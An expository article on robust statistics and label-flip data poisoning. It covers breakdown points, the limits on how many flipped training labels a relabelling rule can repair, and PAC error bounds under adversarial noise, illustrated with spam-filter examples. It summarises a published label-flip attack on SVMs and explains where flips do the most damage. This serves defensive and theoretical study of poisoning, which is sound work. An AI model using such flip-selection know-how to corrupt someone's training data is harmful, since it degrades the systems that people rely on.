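# Breakdown points and the number of flipped training labels that relabelling can repair

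## Flipped labels, relabelling rules and the breakdown point

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as spam and legitimate mail. It learns from training examples, each of which pairs an input with a label naming its class. Some labels may be wrong, either because an annotator made a mistake or because someone who wants the spam filter to fail marked legitimate mail as spam. A label flip is a training example whose label has changed to a wrong class while its input has stayed the same. Relabelling defences try to find these examples and restore their original labels before or during training.

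Robust statistics, the study of how far bad data can push an estimate, helps determine how many flips such a defence can repair. Its main measure for large amounts of bad data is the breakdown point, the smallest fraction of corrupted data that can make an estimator's output arbitrarily bad. An estimator here is any procedure that turns data into an answer, whether one number or a fitted classifier.

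Suppose $m$ of the labels in a set of $n$ training examples $(x_1,y_1),\dots,(x_n,y_n)$ are flipped. The defender receives the resulting dataset without knowing which labels are wrong, and often without knowing $m$. A relabelling rule is any procedure that takes this dataset and returns the same inputs with revised labels.

### Random and adversarial flips

Random flips occur at a fixed rate, regardless of which examples matter most. An adversary who knows the data instead flips the labels that do the most damage, up to a set limit. The same number of flips can therefore do very different amounts of harm in the two cases.

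Xiao, Xiao and Eckert formalise the adversary's problem in *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines* (2012). The two classes are $-1$ and $+1$, and $z_i$ equals 1 if the adversary flips example $i$ and 0 otherwise, so the tainted label is $y_i' = y_i(1-2z_i)$. Each flip has a cost $c_i$, and the total cost $\sum_i c_i z_i$ must stay within a budget $C$. If every $c_i$ is 1, the budget is a cap on the number of flips, $m$. The adversary seeks the flips that maximise the test-set loss of the classifier trained on the tainted data.

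Finding the most damaging set of labels to flip is hard, because each flip can change the classifier and therefore the effect of every other flip. Choosing 20 labels out of 300 gives more than $7\times10^{30}$ combinations, and Xiao and colleagues abandoned an exhaustive search after a month on a 12-core machine. Their practical attack selects labels that fit the original classifier badly but will fit the classifier trained on the tainted data well.

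Xiao and colleagues tested the attack on support vector machines (SVMs), which separate two classes with as wide a margin as possible. On two artificial datasets of 100 training points, 20 chosen flips raised the error of an SVM with a curved boundary from 3.2% to 32.4% and from 5.1% to 40.8%. Twenty random flips hardly changed the error. On many of ten real datasets, with 200 training points from each, flipping 20 chosen labels raised the same kind of SVM's error to 50%, no better than chance on the balanced test sets. The attack only approximates the worst possible set of 20 flips, which would do at least this much damage.

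The number of flipped labels that ruins training also depends on the learner. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) compared several classifiers on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. With 20% of labels flipped, logistic regression, which draws straight boundaries, lost about 7 points of accuracy, while a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, lost less than 1. A breakdown point is defined for a particular procedure under the worst possible placement of the bad data. It therefore applies to adversarial flips, and a procedure may survive many more random ones.

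### Relabelling, removal and down-weighting

Relabelling is one of several defences known as sanitization. Others remove suspicious examples or give them less weight in training; removing an example is equivalent to giving it zero weight. Relabelling keeps every input and, when the new label is correct, recovers an example that removal would have discarded.

Relabelling also does more harm than removal when the rule marks a correct label as suspicious. The rule in *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks* (2018), which assigns labels from each point's nearest neighbours, can also relabel genuine points, for instance where the two classes overlap. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 labels are flipped, and that a two-class rule marks 120 examples as suspicious, 80 of them rightly. Removing all 120 leaves 880 examples with 20 wrong labels, or about 2%. Changing all 120 labels leaves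 1,000 examples with 60 wrong labels, or 6%, because the rule missed 20 flips and changed 40 correct labels. Relabelling has still cut the number of errors from 100 to 60, but an adversary can try to choose flips that cause as many false corrections as possible.

### Nine numbers and three averages

The breakdown point is easiest to grasp without any labels at all. Take the nine numbers

3, 4, 4, 5, 6, 6, 7, 8, 11.

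The mean of the nine values is 6, and so is their median, the middle value in sorted order. If somebody mistypes the 11 as 1,100, the mean rises to 127 but the median stays at 6. Larger typos would raise the mean without limit, so one bad value in nine is enough to break it.

It takes many more bad values to ruin the median. If the adversary replaces the four smallest numbers with 1,100, the sorted list becomes 6, 6, 7, 8, 11 followed by four copies of 1,100, and the median is 11. That is a poor summary of the original data, but it is still one of the genuine numbers, and it stays at 11 however large the four bad values become. With a fifth bad value, the middle value is itself bad, so the adversary can set the median to any number.

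The trimmed mean lies between the two. *Finite-sample properties of the trimmed mean* (Oliveira, Orenstein and Rico, 2025) defines it as the mean after discarding the $k$ smallest and $k$ largest values. With $k=2$, the trimmed mean of the clean data is 5.6. Trimming removes two huge values, but a third would stay in the average and could make it arbitrarily large.

| Estimator | Clean data | After one typo (11 to 1,100) | Breakdown point, replacing values | Breakdown point, adding values |
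|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 6 | 127 | 1/9 | 1/10 |
| Trimmed mean, $k=2$ | 5.6 | 5.6 | 3/9 | 3/12 |
| Median | 6 | 6 | 5/9 | 9/18 |

The last two columns follow two standard definitions. In the replacement version, the adversary overwrites $m$ of the $n$ data points. If $X$ is the clean dataset, $T$ the estimator and $X_m$ any dataset obtained by overwriting $m$ points, the breakdown point is

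$$\min\left\{\frac{m}{n} : \sup_{X_m}\lVert T(X_m)-T(X)\rVert=\infty\right\}.$$

The supremum is the worst case over all the values the adversary could insert. In the addition version, all $n$ clean points stay and the adversary adds $m$ new ones, so the bad fraction is $m/(n+m)$. *Finite sample breakdown point of multivariate regression depth median* (Zuo, 2020) gives replacement breakdown points of $1/n$ for the mean and $\lfloor (n+1)/2\rfloor/n$ for the median, where the brackets mean rounding down. The addition breakdown points are $1/(n+1)$ for the mean and $1/2$ for the median.

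Some authors set the breakdown point one step lower. *Robustness, breakdown points, and 1-dimensional location M-estimators* (2003), a set of MIT course notes, defines it as the largest share of replaced values that an estimator tolerates, which is 0 for the mean and 4/9 for the median of nine numbers. By a theorem in the notes, the value at rank $j$ in sorted order tolerates the smaller of $j-1$ and $n-j$ replacements. The trimmed mean with $k=2$ averages ranks 3 to 7, and it tolerates two replacements because ranks 3 and 7, the least robust of these, each tolerate two.

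Label flips fit the replacement version of the breakdown point, since the dataset keeps its size. *Trimming Stability Selection increases variable selection robustness* (2021) states the definition for pairs of an input and a response, where $m$ pairs can be changed in any way. Label flips are much more restricted, because the input must stay the same and the label can only change to another class. A procedure that withstands any $m$ replacements therefore withstands any $m$ flips, but the reverse need not hold. The definition also needs adapting before it is much use for classifiers, because neither a label nor a predicted class can go to infinity.

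### Where the definition came from

Frank Hampel introduced the breakdown point in his 1968 doctoral thesis at Berkeley and published a slightly different version in *A General Qualitative Definition of Robustness* (Hampel, 1971). Both versions were asymptotic, meaning that they considered how far the probability distribution of the data, in effect an infinitely large sample, could move before the estimate became useless. David Donoho and Peter Huberduly gave two versions for finite samples in a 1983 paper, one counting added data points and the other counting replaced ones. Davies and Gather (2005), in *Breakdown and groups*, also credit a 1982 work by Donoho.

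Zuo traces the notion back further, to a 1967 paper by Joseph Hodges. Hampel (2005), in *Discussion of "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*, acknowledged Hodges as an inspiration but noted that the term does not appear in that paper. He added that Hodges's "tolerance of extreme values" is not even formally a special case of Hampel's own concept.

Hampel never saw a need for a general finite-sample definition and thought that different problems called for different ones. Huber (2009), in *On the Non-Optimality of Optimal Procedures*, took nearly the opposite view. He suggested that the asymptotic definition may have misled people, since the breakdown point is most useful in small samples. He argued that a large, heavily contaminated sample may contain enough data to model the contamination instead of merely resisting it. This argument has some force when labels are flipped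 at random, because one can hope to estimate a fixed flip rate. It is much weaker when an adversary can change the pattern of flips. A finite-sample definition that counts flips also suits this problem better than an asymptotic one, since a training set is finite and the number of flips allowed is a whole number.

An estimator can have a high breakdown point and still be inaccurate. Klooster and Nielsen (2025), in *On (in)consistency of M-estimators under contamination*, show that the median stays bounded as long as more than half the data are good, but can settle on the wrong value when the bad data all lie on one side. If 20% of a large sample lies far to the right, the overall median falls at the point with 62.5% of the good data below it, because $0.5/0.8=0.625$. For normally distributed good data, that is about 0.32 standard deviations too high, and collecting more data of the same kind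 does not reduce the error. Similarly, a relabelling defence can leave many wrong labels in place without breaking down.

The local counterpart of the breakdown point is the influence function, the rate at which an estimate changes when a vanishingly small weight of data is placed at one point. Hampel thought of the influence function as a slope and the breakdown point as a guide to how far that slope can be trusted. His rule of thumb was that straight-line extrapolation is very accurate up to about a quarter of the breakdown point. Huber warned that a bounded influence function does not by itself guarantee robustness, and advised checking at least the breakdown point.

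### Relabelling and training as one estimator

A relabelling rule $R$ turns a dataset into another dataset, and a training procedure $A$ turns that into a classifier. Together they form an estimator, $A(R(\text{data}))$, so we can study its breakdown point.

In 1985 Hampel studied a simpler kind of cleaning. He worked out the breakdown points of the mean combined with various rules for rejecting outliers, and later recalled his surprise at how well they explained the rules' sometimes unexpectedly bad performance. The nine numbers show how such a rule can fail. Suppose the analyst discards anything more than three standard deviations from the mean and then averages the rest. After the typo the mean is 127 and the standard deviation is about 365, so the value 1,100 is only 2.67 standard deviations from the mean and is kept. In fact, no value among nine can be more than $(n-1)/\sqrt{n}=8/3$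 standard deviations from the mean, so the rule never removes anything and the breakdown point is still 1/9.

The cleaning step can instead measure each value's distance from the median, in units of the median distance. Here the median is 6 and the median distance from it is 2, so 1,100 is 547 units away and any reasonable cutoff removes it. With a cutoff of ten units, for example, it takes five bad values to break the same final average. Changing only the cleaning step has therefore raised the breakdown point of the whole procedure from 1/9 to 5/9.

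Suppose that after any $m$ flips the relabelling rule leaves at most $g$ wrong labels, counting both the flips it missed and the errors it introduced. If the training procedure tolerates any $g$ wrong labels, then the rule and the procedure together tolerate any $m$ flips. The hard part is proving a useful $g$ for the worst placement of the flips, since an average over random flips is not enough.

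A rule that puts every example in the same class, whatever the data, can never break down, but it is worthless. Davies and Gather point out that, more generally, a breakdown point of 1 is attainable unless the allowed estimators are restricted. One of their examples is ordinary least squares with its answer clipped to lie between $-n$ and $n$. It can be wildly wrong but never infinite, so formally it never breaks down. The median owes its special status to the restriction that shifting all the data by some amount must shift the estimate by the same amount. Relabelling needs its own restriction, one that makes the rule's output depend on the labels it receives. Another comment on their paper, also titled *Discussion of "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*, recommends keeping to "the spirit, not the letter" of any definition of breakdown, which seems right here.

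Three questions about flipped labels remain. The first is what fraction of labels must be flipped before no rule can repair them, even with unlimited computing power. With two classes, one half is the natural first guess, but the structure of the data can make the limit much lower. The second is how close known rules provably come to that limit in the worst case. The third is how much of the theory still holds for deep networks, where training may not find the best fit and the fitted network may memorize the wrong labels.

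## Why no relabelling rule can undo too many flips

Suppose a company trains a spam filter on 1,000 messages, 20 of which are issues of the same newsletter. Ten of these are labelled "spam" and ten "legitimate". Either the newsletter is spam and someone flipped ten labels, or it is legitimate and someone flipped the other ten. Both cases produce the same file, so a relabelling rule that gives the right answer in one case gives the wrong answer in the other, however much computing power it uses.

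How often this can happen depends on which labellings of the training inputs are admissible, meaning that the defender thinks they could be true. In the newsletter example, the defender is sure of the other 980 labels and knows that all 20 issues belong in the same class, so exactly two labellings are admissible.

### Two truths behind one dataset

The general argument has four premises:

1. The rule receives the inputs, the observed labels and the set of admissible labellings, and nothing else.
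2. The adversary can flip any $m$ labels.
3. At least two labellings are admissible.
4. The rule must return the true labelling exactly, whichever admissible labelling that is.

Let $y$ and $y'$ be two admissible labellings that differ on $D$ examples, and take $D$ to be even for now. If the truth is $y$, the adversary changes half of the disputed labels to their values in $y'$. If the truth is $y'$, the adversary changes the other half to their values in $y$. Either way, $D/2$ flips produce the same observed labels. By premise 1 the rule returns the same answer in both cases, but premise 4 requires different answers. Randomizing the rule does not help, because the probabilities of returning $y$ and $y'$ add up to at most 1, so under one of the two truths the rule is right at most half the time.

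When $D$ is odd, one truth needs $(D+1)/2$ flips and the other needs one fewer. A rule can therefore undo every set of $m$ flips only if any two admissible labellings differ on at least $2m+1$ examples. This condition is also enough. Let the rule pick the admissible labelling that disagrees with the fewest observed labels. The truth disagrees with at most $m$ of them, and any other admissible labelling disagrees with at least $(2m+1)-m=m+1$. If $D_{\min}$ is the smallest number of examples on which two admissible labellings differ, the largest number of flips that a rule can always undo is

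$$m^*=\left\lfloor\frac{D_{\min}-1}{2}\right\rfloor .$$

The same formula gives the number of errors that an error-correcting code can fix. The designer of a code can choose codewords that lie far apart, but a defender cannot choose the distances because they depend on the data. Since $D_{\min}$ cannot exceed $n$, the number of flips that a rule can always undo is less than half the number of labels, however many classes there are.

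The fraction of flipped labels that can be repaired comes close to one half when the defender knows that all 1,000 examples belong to the same class but not which one. The only admissible labellings are then "all positive" and "all negative", which differ on every example, so $m^*=499$, or 49.9%. The best rule is a majority vote. With the classes coded as 0 and 1 and an odd number of examples, this is the median of the labels. With nine labels it tolerates four flips, just as the median of nine numbers tolerates four bad values.

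For the newsletter, $D_{\min}=20$ and $m^*=9$, or 0.9% of the training set. This limit does not depend on the size of the rest of the training set. If the company collects another 9,000 messages whose labels are beyond doubt, the guarantee still covers nine flips, which is now 0.09%. A percentage quoted for a whole dataset therefore mostly reflects the smallest group of examples that could plausibly have either label.

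If every labelling is admissible, two of them differ on a single example, so $m^*=0$. One flip turns the true labelling into another admissible one, so it cannot be detected. This case matters in practice because large neural networks can fit every labelling of their training data, so a defender who uses only the network to judge which labels are plausible cannot rule out any labelling.

The defender can raise $D_{\min}$ by ruling labellings out, but risks ruling out the correct one. Suppose the company decides in advance that newsletters are always legitimate. Only one labelling is then admissible, so the rule can undo any number of flips. But if the newsletter is actually spam, the rule changes 20 correct labels into wrong ones, even when nobody has tampered with the data.

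### Repairing most of the labels

Exact repair is a strict standard. Suppose the 1,000 messages are ranked by how many links they contain, with no ties, and the spam is everything above some unknown cutoff. Moving the cutoff past one message changes one label, so $D_{\min}=1$ and no rule is guaranteed to undo even a single flip. But a single wrong label next to the cutoff hardly matters, so it is more useful to ask how many wrong labels a rule can leave behind.

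If at most $m$ labels were flipped, choosing the admissible labelling nearest to the observed labels leaves at most $2m$ labels wrong. The true labelling is admissible and differs from the observed labels on at most $m$ examples, so the nearest admissible labelling does too. The true and chosen labellings therefore differ from each other on at most $2m$ examples.

If two admissible labellings differ on exactly $2m$ examples, no rule can guarantee fewer than $m$ wrong labels against an adversary who can flip $m$. The adversary can produce the same dataset from either labelling by flipping $m$ of the disputed labels. Whatever the rule returns for that dataset, each of the $2m$ disputed labels is wrong under at least one of the two labellings. The errors under the two labellings therefore add up to at least $2m$, so at least one of them gives $m$ or more. Leaving the data alone also gives $m$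 wrong labels.

For the ranked messages, such pairs exist for every $m$ up to 500, since two cutoffs can lie any distance apart. In the worst case, therefore, no relabelling rule does better than leaving the labels alone. Picking the nearest admissible labelling can even do worse, leaving $2m$ errors where doing nothing would have left $m$. The adversary does best by putting all the flips next to the cutoff, because flips elsewhere are easier to repair. For example, a lone "legitimate" label far above the cutoff stands out, so a rule can safely correct it.

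Relabelling does better in the newsletter example. If the adversary can flip 50 labels, doing nothing may leave 50 wrong. A rule that restores the 980 labels the defender is sure of and splits the 20 newsletters evenly between the two classes leaves exactly ten wrong. Although exact repair fails at ten flips, this rule cuts the worst case from 50 errors to ten. Giving all 20 newsletters the same label would leave either none or 20 wrong.

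### The classical one-half bound

The limit of one half for the median comes from a similar construction. Hannu Oja's *Discussion of "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather* (2005) gives a short version. It uses an even number of values and an equivariant estimator, meaning one that, like the median, shifts by the same amount as the data. Adding $c$ to the first half of the values gives one corrupted dataset, and subtracting $c$ from the second half gives another. Each keeps half of the clean values. The first dataset is the second shifted by $c$, so the two estimates differ by $c$. As $c$ grows, at least one of them must move arbitrarily far from the clean estimate.

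Davies and Gather turn this into a general theorem. Suppose that a transformation of the data leaves a share $\Delta$ of the $n$ data points where they are, and that repeating it pushes the estimate towards infinity. Every equivariant estimator then has a breakdown point of at most

$$\frac{1}{n}\left\lfloor\frac{n-n\Delta+1}{2}\right\rfloor .$$

A shift moves every point, so $\Delta=0$ and the bound is about one half. In linear regression, the transformation tilts the fitted plane, and $\Delta$ is the largest share of the data that a tilt can leave in place.

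Swapping the newsletter's class leaves 980 of the 1,000 labels unchanged, so $\Delta=0.98$ and the formula gives a bound of $\lfloor 10.5\rfloor/1000$, or ten flips in 1,000. This matches the number of flips at which exact repair first fails. The theorem does not formally cover labels, but its proof relies on the same step, corrupting half of whatever distinguishes two versions of the data.

The theorem does not cover labels because swapping two classes twice restores the original labelling, so repeating the swap cannot push anything to infinity. In logistic regression, the natural symmetries are swapping the classes and rescaling or shifting the inputs, and neither kind satisfies the theorem's conditions. An estimator that sets every coefficient to zero respects both kinds of symmetry and never breaks down. Davies and Gather also describe a more sensible estimator, which penalises large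 scores and has a breakdown point of $1-k/n$ with $k$ input variables and $n$ examples. With ten variables and 1,000 examples, its coefficients stay bounded until the adversary has replaced 990 examples. Peter Rousseeuw, commenting on the paper, also lists logistic regression as a case without a nontrivial bound, and Xuming He remarks that the symmetries available in such problems might be very limited. A classifier with bounded coefficients can still put every message in the wrong class.

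The later *Addendum to the discussion of "Breakdown and groups"* (Davies and Gather, 2006) comes closer to the problem of labels. It defines breakdown as the point where the estimate stops being well defined. If a transformation leaves the dataset unchanged but ought to change the answer, no equivariant estimator can give an answer. For a group of $k$ transformations, mixing equal parts of the $k$ transformed versions of the data produces such a dataset and replaces at most $(k-1)/k$ of the original. Swapping two classes gives $k=2$ and a bound of one half, and the newsletter with ten labels of each kind is such a dataset.

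Hampel disagreed with Davies and Gather about how much of this depends on equivariance. He pointed out that his definition of the breakdown point doesn't mention equivariance, and that he had explicitly had correlation statistics in mind, where he saw no equivariance at all. Davies and Gather (2005), in *Rejoinder to "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*, answered with a small experiment on 20 data points with a rank correlation of −0.332. They moved points one at a time towards an increasing curve, and the correlation was 0.278 after three moves, 0.878 after nine and 1 after 14. One definition counts the last value as breakdown, but every value along the way was a reasonable description of the data at that stage. By contrast, when they moved values in a sample of 20 far to the right one at a time, the median stayed near zero for nine moves and jumped to about 100 at the tenth.

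Flipped labels can cause sudden or gradual failure. A majority vote on the newsletter is right after nine flips and can be wrong about all 20 issues after 11. The cutoff among the ranked messages instead moves gradually, by up to two places for each flip. For problems like this, a curve of errors against flips would be more informative than a single breakdown point.

Equivariance does not fully explain the median's behaviour either. Davies and Gather consider the sample 1.5, 1.8, 1.3 together with the same three numbers shifted by a large amount $\lambda$. Every equivariant estimator breaks down here, because the two halves are exact copies and nothing marks one of them as genuine. If the fourth value is $1.51+\lambda$ instead of $1.5+\lambda$, the halves no longer match, and one can easily construct an equivariant estimator that does not break down. Hampel replied that such an estimator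 probably has a breakdown point of about 0.005 once the definition also allows small movements of the data. The estimator depends on a tiny difference that ordinary rounding could erase. A defender who settles a ten–ten split by always calling the newsletter legitimate is in a similar position, since this rule only determines which of the two possible truths the defender gets wrong at ten flips.

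### From training labels to new inputs

A company cares more about the messages that arrive next month than about the 1,000 it has already labelled. The probably approximately correct (PAC) framework in learning theory models this situation. It assumes that examples are drawn at random from an unknown distribution and that the true classifier belongs to a known family. The learner's error is its chance of misclassifying a new example from the same distribution. Corruption puts a lower bound on this error too, and collecting more data does not remove it.

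The early result is by Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*. In their model each example falls into the adversary's hands with probability $\eta$, and the adversary can then replace both its input and its label. Chance decides which examples the adversary controls. Kearns and Li show that a learner can guarantee an error below $\varepsilon$ only if

$$\eta<\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}.$$

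The proof again constructs two truths that produce the same data. Two classifiers agree that an input $v$ is positive and that $x$ is negative, but the first makes $u$ positive and $w$ negative, and the second does the reverse. Under either truth, whichever of $u$ and $w$ is positive makes up a share $\varepsilon$ of the genuine positive examples, and $v$ makes up the rest. If the first classifier is true, the adversary inserts $w$ among the positives, so $u$ appears there with frequency $(1-\eta)\varepsilon$ and $w$ with frequency $\eta$. If the second is true, the adversary inserts $u$, and the two frequencies are swapped. They are equal when $\eta=(1-\eta)\varepsilon$, which rearranges to the bound above. The adversary does the same with the negatives. The learner then sees identical data under both truths, and any fixed answer about $u$ and $w$ is too inaccurate under one of them. A learner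 can guarantee 90% accuracy only if the corruption rate is below about 9.1%.

Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz (1999), in *PAC Learning with Nasty Noise*, studied a more powerful adversary, which sees the whole clean dataset before choosing which examples to corrupt, up to a share of about $\eta$. Under this nasty noise, a learner that assigns one fixed class to each input can guarantee an error of $2\eta$ and no better. Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* that nasty noise is at least as hard for the learner as malicious noise, where the best guarantee is $\eta/(1-\eta)$. With unlimited computing time, both guarantees are proportional to $\eta$ when $\eta$ is small. Blanc and colleagues show that if an algorithm must run quickly and cope with any input distribution, whatever it can learn under malicious noise it can also learn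 under nasty noise at the same rate, with up to about $\eta$ in extra error. If a fast algorithm has to handle only one known distribution, the rates it can tolerate under the two kinds of noise may differ by an arbitrarily large factor, given a standard cryptographic assumption.

Restricting the adversary to label flips does not improve the $2\eta$ guarantee. Blanc (2026), in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, explains why with an example much like the newsletter. Two classifiers disagree about one input that makes up a share $2\eta$ of the data, and the adversary flips half of that input's labels. The learner has to pick a class for the input, and if it picks wrongly, it misclassifies the whole $2\eta$.

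Blanc's own contribution is to show how much a learner gains from being allowed to answer at random. For the frequent input, a coin toss is wrong half the time whichever label is correct, so the error is $\eta$ instead of $2\eta$. Similarly, choosing one admissible labelling of the training data risks $2m$ errors, and splitting the disputed labels reduces this to $m$. The table lists the best possible guarantees, omitting a small extra error that shrinks as the dataset grows.

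| What the adversary can do at rate $\eta$ | One fixed class per input | Random answers allowed | Both at $\eta=10\%$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip the labels of chosen examples | $2\eta$ | $\eta$ | 20% and 10% |
| Replace examples selected by chance (malicious) | $\eta/(1-\eta)$ | $\eta/(2(1-\eta))$ | 11.1% and 5.6% |
| Replace chosen examples (nasty), input distribution unknown | $2\eta$ | $3\eta/2$ | 20% and 15% |
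| Replace chosen examples (nasty), input distribution known | $2\eta$ | $\eta$ | 20% and 10% |

The malicious row also explains a discrepancy in the literature. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025), a survey, gives the largest tolerable malicious rate as $2\varepsilon/(1+2\varepsilon)$, not $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$. The survey's figure is the limit for random answers, since it is the solution of $\eta/(2(1-\eta))=\varepsilon$ for $\eta$.

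Blanc's method for label flips is simple to state. With the classes written as $-1$ and $+1$, the learner looks for a score $h(x)$ between $-1$ and $1$ such that every classifier $c$ in the family satisfies, up to a small tolerance,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[c(x)\,(y-h(x))\big]\le 0,$$

where $y$ is the observed label and the average runs over the training data. The learner then answers $+1$ with probability $(1+h(x))/2$. A line of algebra shows that this random answer disagrees with $c$ no more often than the observed labels do, and this holds for every $c$ at once. The true classifier disagrees with the observed labels on a share of at most about $\eta$, so the learner's error on the training inputs is at most about $\eta$ as well, and with enough data the bound carries over to new inputs. For the newsletter with ten labels each way, a suitable score is 0.

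Random answers are undesirable in a spam filter, but they are only necessary when a single input is very common. Blanc shows that if no input is that common, the learner can make its random choices once, fix the results, and obtain an ordinary classifier with nearly the same error. No single learner attains the best guarantee against both malicious noise and label flips, so a defender has to decide which adversary to prepare for. The learner that is best against malicious noise guarantees an error of $3\eta/2$ against label flips, which is still better than the $2\eta$ of the best fixed answers.

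All of these guarantees measure error against the true classifier. Error is also commonly measured against the corrupted labels, and in that case fitting the data as well as possible achieves an error of about $\eta$. A company that tests its filter on messages with the same flips would be measuring error against the corrupted labels, and it could not tell from the test which version of the newsletter's labels was right.

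### Why random flips are easier

In each of these arguments, the adversary concentrates the flips on the examples where two possible true labellings disagree. Random flips are rarely concentrated this way. In the standard model, which Angluin and Laird introduced in 1988, each label flips independently with the same probability $\eta$. If the true labelling and a false one differ on $D$ examples, the true one disagrees with about $\eta D$ of the observed labels there, and the false one with about $(1-\eta)D$. As long as $\eta$ is below one half, the true labelling fits better on average, and the larger $D$ is, the less likely the false one is to fit better by chance.

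At a random flip rate of 20%, about 200 of the 1,000 messages have wrong labels, more than 20 times the nine that a rule can always undo. A majority vote on the newsletter still succeeds unless ten or more of its 20 labels flip, so its probability of failure is about 0.26%. At a flip rate of 40%, the probability of failure rises to 24%. If the newsletter had 200 issues instead of 20, the probability of failure would be about 0.3% even at the 40% rate.

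So the one-half threshold applies to large groups and does not guarantee that a rule can repair every individual label. If every labelling is admissible, the other labels give no information about a given label, and at a flip rate of 20% about a fifth of labels stay wrong. A good classifier can still be learned from randomly flipped labels below the threshold. Blanc and colleagues note that many efficient algorithms have versions that reach arbitrarily high accuracy at any random flip rate bounded away from one half, given enough data. Adversarial flips at a rate of 10%, by contrast, can force an error of 20% on a classifier that gives fixed answers, no matter how much data there is.

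The threshold is easy to see in the classifier studied in *An Average Classification Algorithm* (van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson, 2015). For each new input, it adds the similarities to positive training examples, subtracts the similarities to negative ones, and classifies by the sign of the total. In a very large sample, random flips at rate $\sigma$ multiply this total by $1-2\sigma$. At $\sigma=0.4$ the total shrinks to a fifth of its clean value but keeps its sign, so the decision stays the same. At $\sigma=0.5$ the total is zero, and beyond that its sign reverses. In a finite sample, the sampling error does not shrink with the total, so keeping the same ratio of signal to sampling error at $\sigma=0.4$ takes about 25 times as many examples.

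Not every learner gets this benefit. Van Rooyen and colleagues recount a result by Long and Servedio about methods that minimise a convex loss, such as logistic regression and boosting. On one dataset concentrated on three points in the plane, these methods do no better than guessing at any nonzero flip rate when restricted to straight boundaries through the origin, even though the data still contain the information needed to do better.

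The tolerable rate of bad examples also depends on whether the learner sees both classes. Kearns and Li study learners that receive only positive examples of a monomial, a rule that requires several yes-or-no conditions to hold at once. With $n$ variables and a target error of $\varepsilon$, the tolerable rate is below $\varepsilon/(n-1)$, whether the bad examples are malicious or only misclassified. For 101 variables and a target error of 10%, this limit is 0.1%.

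Real flip rates are seldom equal across the classes, and seldom known. Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues (2016), in *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise*, worked on a case from nuclear safeguards, where detectors have to separate neutrons from gamma rays. Nobody can produce a pure sample of either for training, because the fission events that release neutrons also release gamma rays, so some labels are wrong from the outset. Let $\pi_0$ be the share of examples labelled 0 that really belong to class 1, and $\pi_1$ the share labelled 1 that really belong to class 0. Blanchard and colleagues show that unlimited data determine both the true classes and the two shares if

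$$\pi_0+\pi_1<1$$

and if neither class's inputs look like a mixture of the other class with something else. Without the inequality, one could swap the names of the classes, replace each share by one minus itself, and explain the same data equally well. The condition on mixtures rules out a subtler confusion. Suppose that 30% of legitimate messages are indistinguishable from spam. The data cannot then show whether these are genuine legitimate messages or spam with flipped labels. The sum may be below 1 even if one of the shares is very high, so the labels of one class can be mostly wrong provided that those of the other are nearly all right.

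With more than two classes, random flips can exceed one half. Suppose there are $K$ classes and a flipped label is equally likely to become any of the $K-1$ wrong ones. The true class keeps a share $1-\eta$ of the labels, and each wrong class receives $\eta/(K-1)$. The true class remains the most common as long as

$$1-\eta>\frac{\eta}{K-1},\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \eta<\frac{K-1}{K}.$$

For ten classes, the threshold is 90% only if the flips are spread evenly across the wrong classes. At a flip rate of 80%, the true class then still has 20% of the labels and each wrong class has about 8.9%. If every flipped "cat" becomes a "dog", the threshold for cats is again 50%, so an adversary would flip labels this way.

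### Trusted labels and short lists

The impossibility argument fails if one of its premises is false, and a defender can make one false in two ways. One is to give the rule information besides the untrusted data. If an employee opens a single issue of the newsletter and confirms that it is spam, only one admissible labelling is left, and the rule can restore all 20 labels. An employee who picked messages at random would have to check about 140 of them for a 95% chance of including at least one issue of the newsletter. One check is enough if the defender first finds the examples on which the admissible labellings disagree and the employee checks one of those.

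Trusted inputs without labels can also help, but only against an adversary who tampers with inputs. Blanc shows that a clean unlabelled sample lowers the best guaranteed error under nasty noise from $3\eta/2$ to $\eta$, because the learner can compare the corrupted inputs with genuine ones. The sample does not improve the worst-case guarantee against label flips, since the inputs are already intact and the guarantee is already $\eta$.

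The other way is to let the rule return several answers and require only that one of them be right. For the newsletter, a list of two labellings always contains the true one, even if the adversary flips all 20 labels. Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant developed both ideas in *Learning from Untrusted Data* (2017). They studied datasets in which only a share $\alpha$ of the points is genuine, possibly well below one half. For a broad family of convex problems, they showed that a list can contain a good answer when its length depends on $\alpha$ and not on the size of the dataset. The list has to grow as $\alpha$ shrinks, because if only a quarter of the data are genuine, the adversary can fill the other three quarters with three equally convincing alternatives.

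A list of candidate labellings is useful only if it is short and somebody can choose from it. When every labelling is admissible, allowing for at most one flip among 1,000 two-class labels leaves 1,001 candidates. If a list of $s$ labellings contains the true one, the defender can find it with at most $s-1$ trusted labels by repeatedly getting a trusted label for an example on which two remaining candidates disagree. Each of these labels eliminates at least one candidate.

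## What counts as breakdown when the output is a class

A predicted class cannot go to infinity, as the usual definition of breakdown requires. The coefficients of a linear classifier can, but this need not change any prediction. The classifier computes a score $b+\beta^{\top}x$ from the input $x$, where $b$ is the intercept and the slope $\beta$ holds one coefficient for each input variable, and it predicts the positive class if the score is above zero. Multiplying $b$ and $\beta$ by the same positive number, however large, doesn't change the sign of the score, so every prediction stays the same.

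The same problem arises outside classification. Stromberg and Ruppert (1992) noted in *Breakdown in nonlinear regression* that the usual breakdown point can change when one reparameterizes the model.

### Exploding and vanishing slopes

Logistic regression converts the score $s$ into a probability, $1/(1+e^{-s})$, and chooses the coefficients that make the observed labels most probable. With labels $y=\pm1$, this means minimising the sum of $\log(1+e^{-ys})$ over the examples. The loss on an example grows without limit as its score becomes more confidently wrong.

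Croux, Flandre and Haesbroeck (2002) proved in *The Breakdown Behavior of the Maximum Likelihood Estimator* that if the estimate on the clean data is finite, adding any fixed number $m$ of points leaves it bounded, wherever the points lie. Künsch, Stefanski and Carroll had asserted in a 1989 paper that a few extreme outliers could send the coefficients to infinity.

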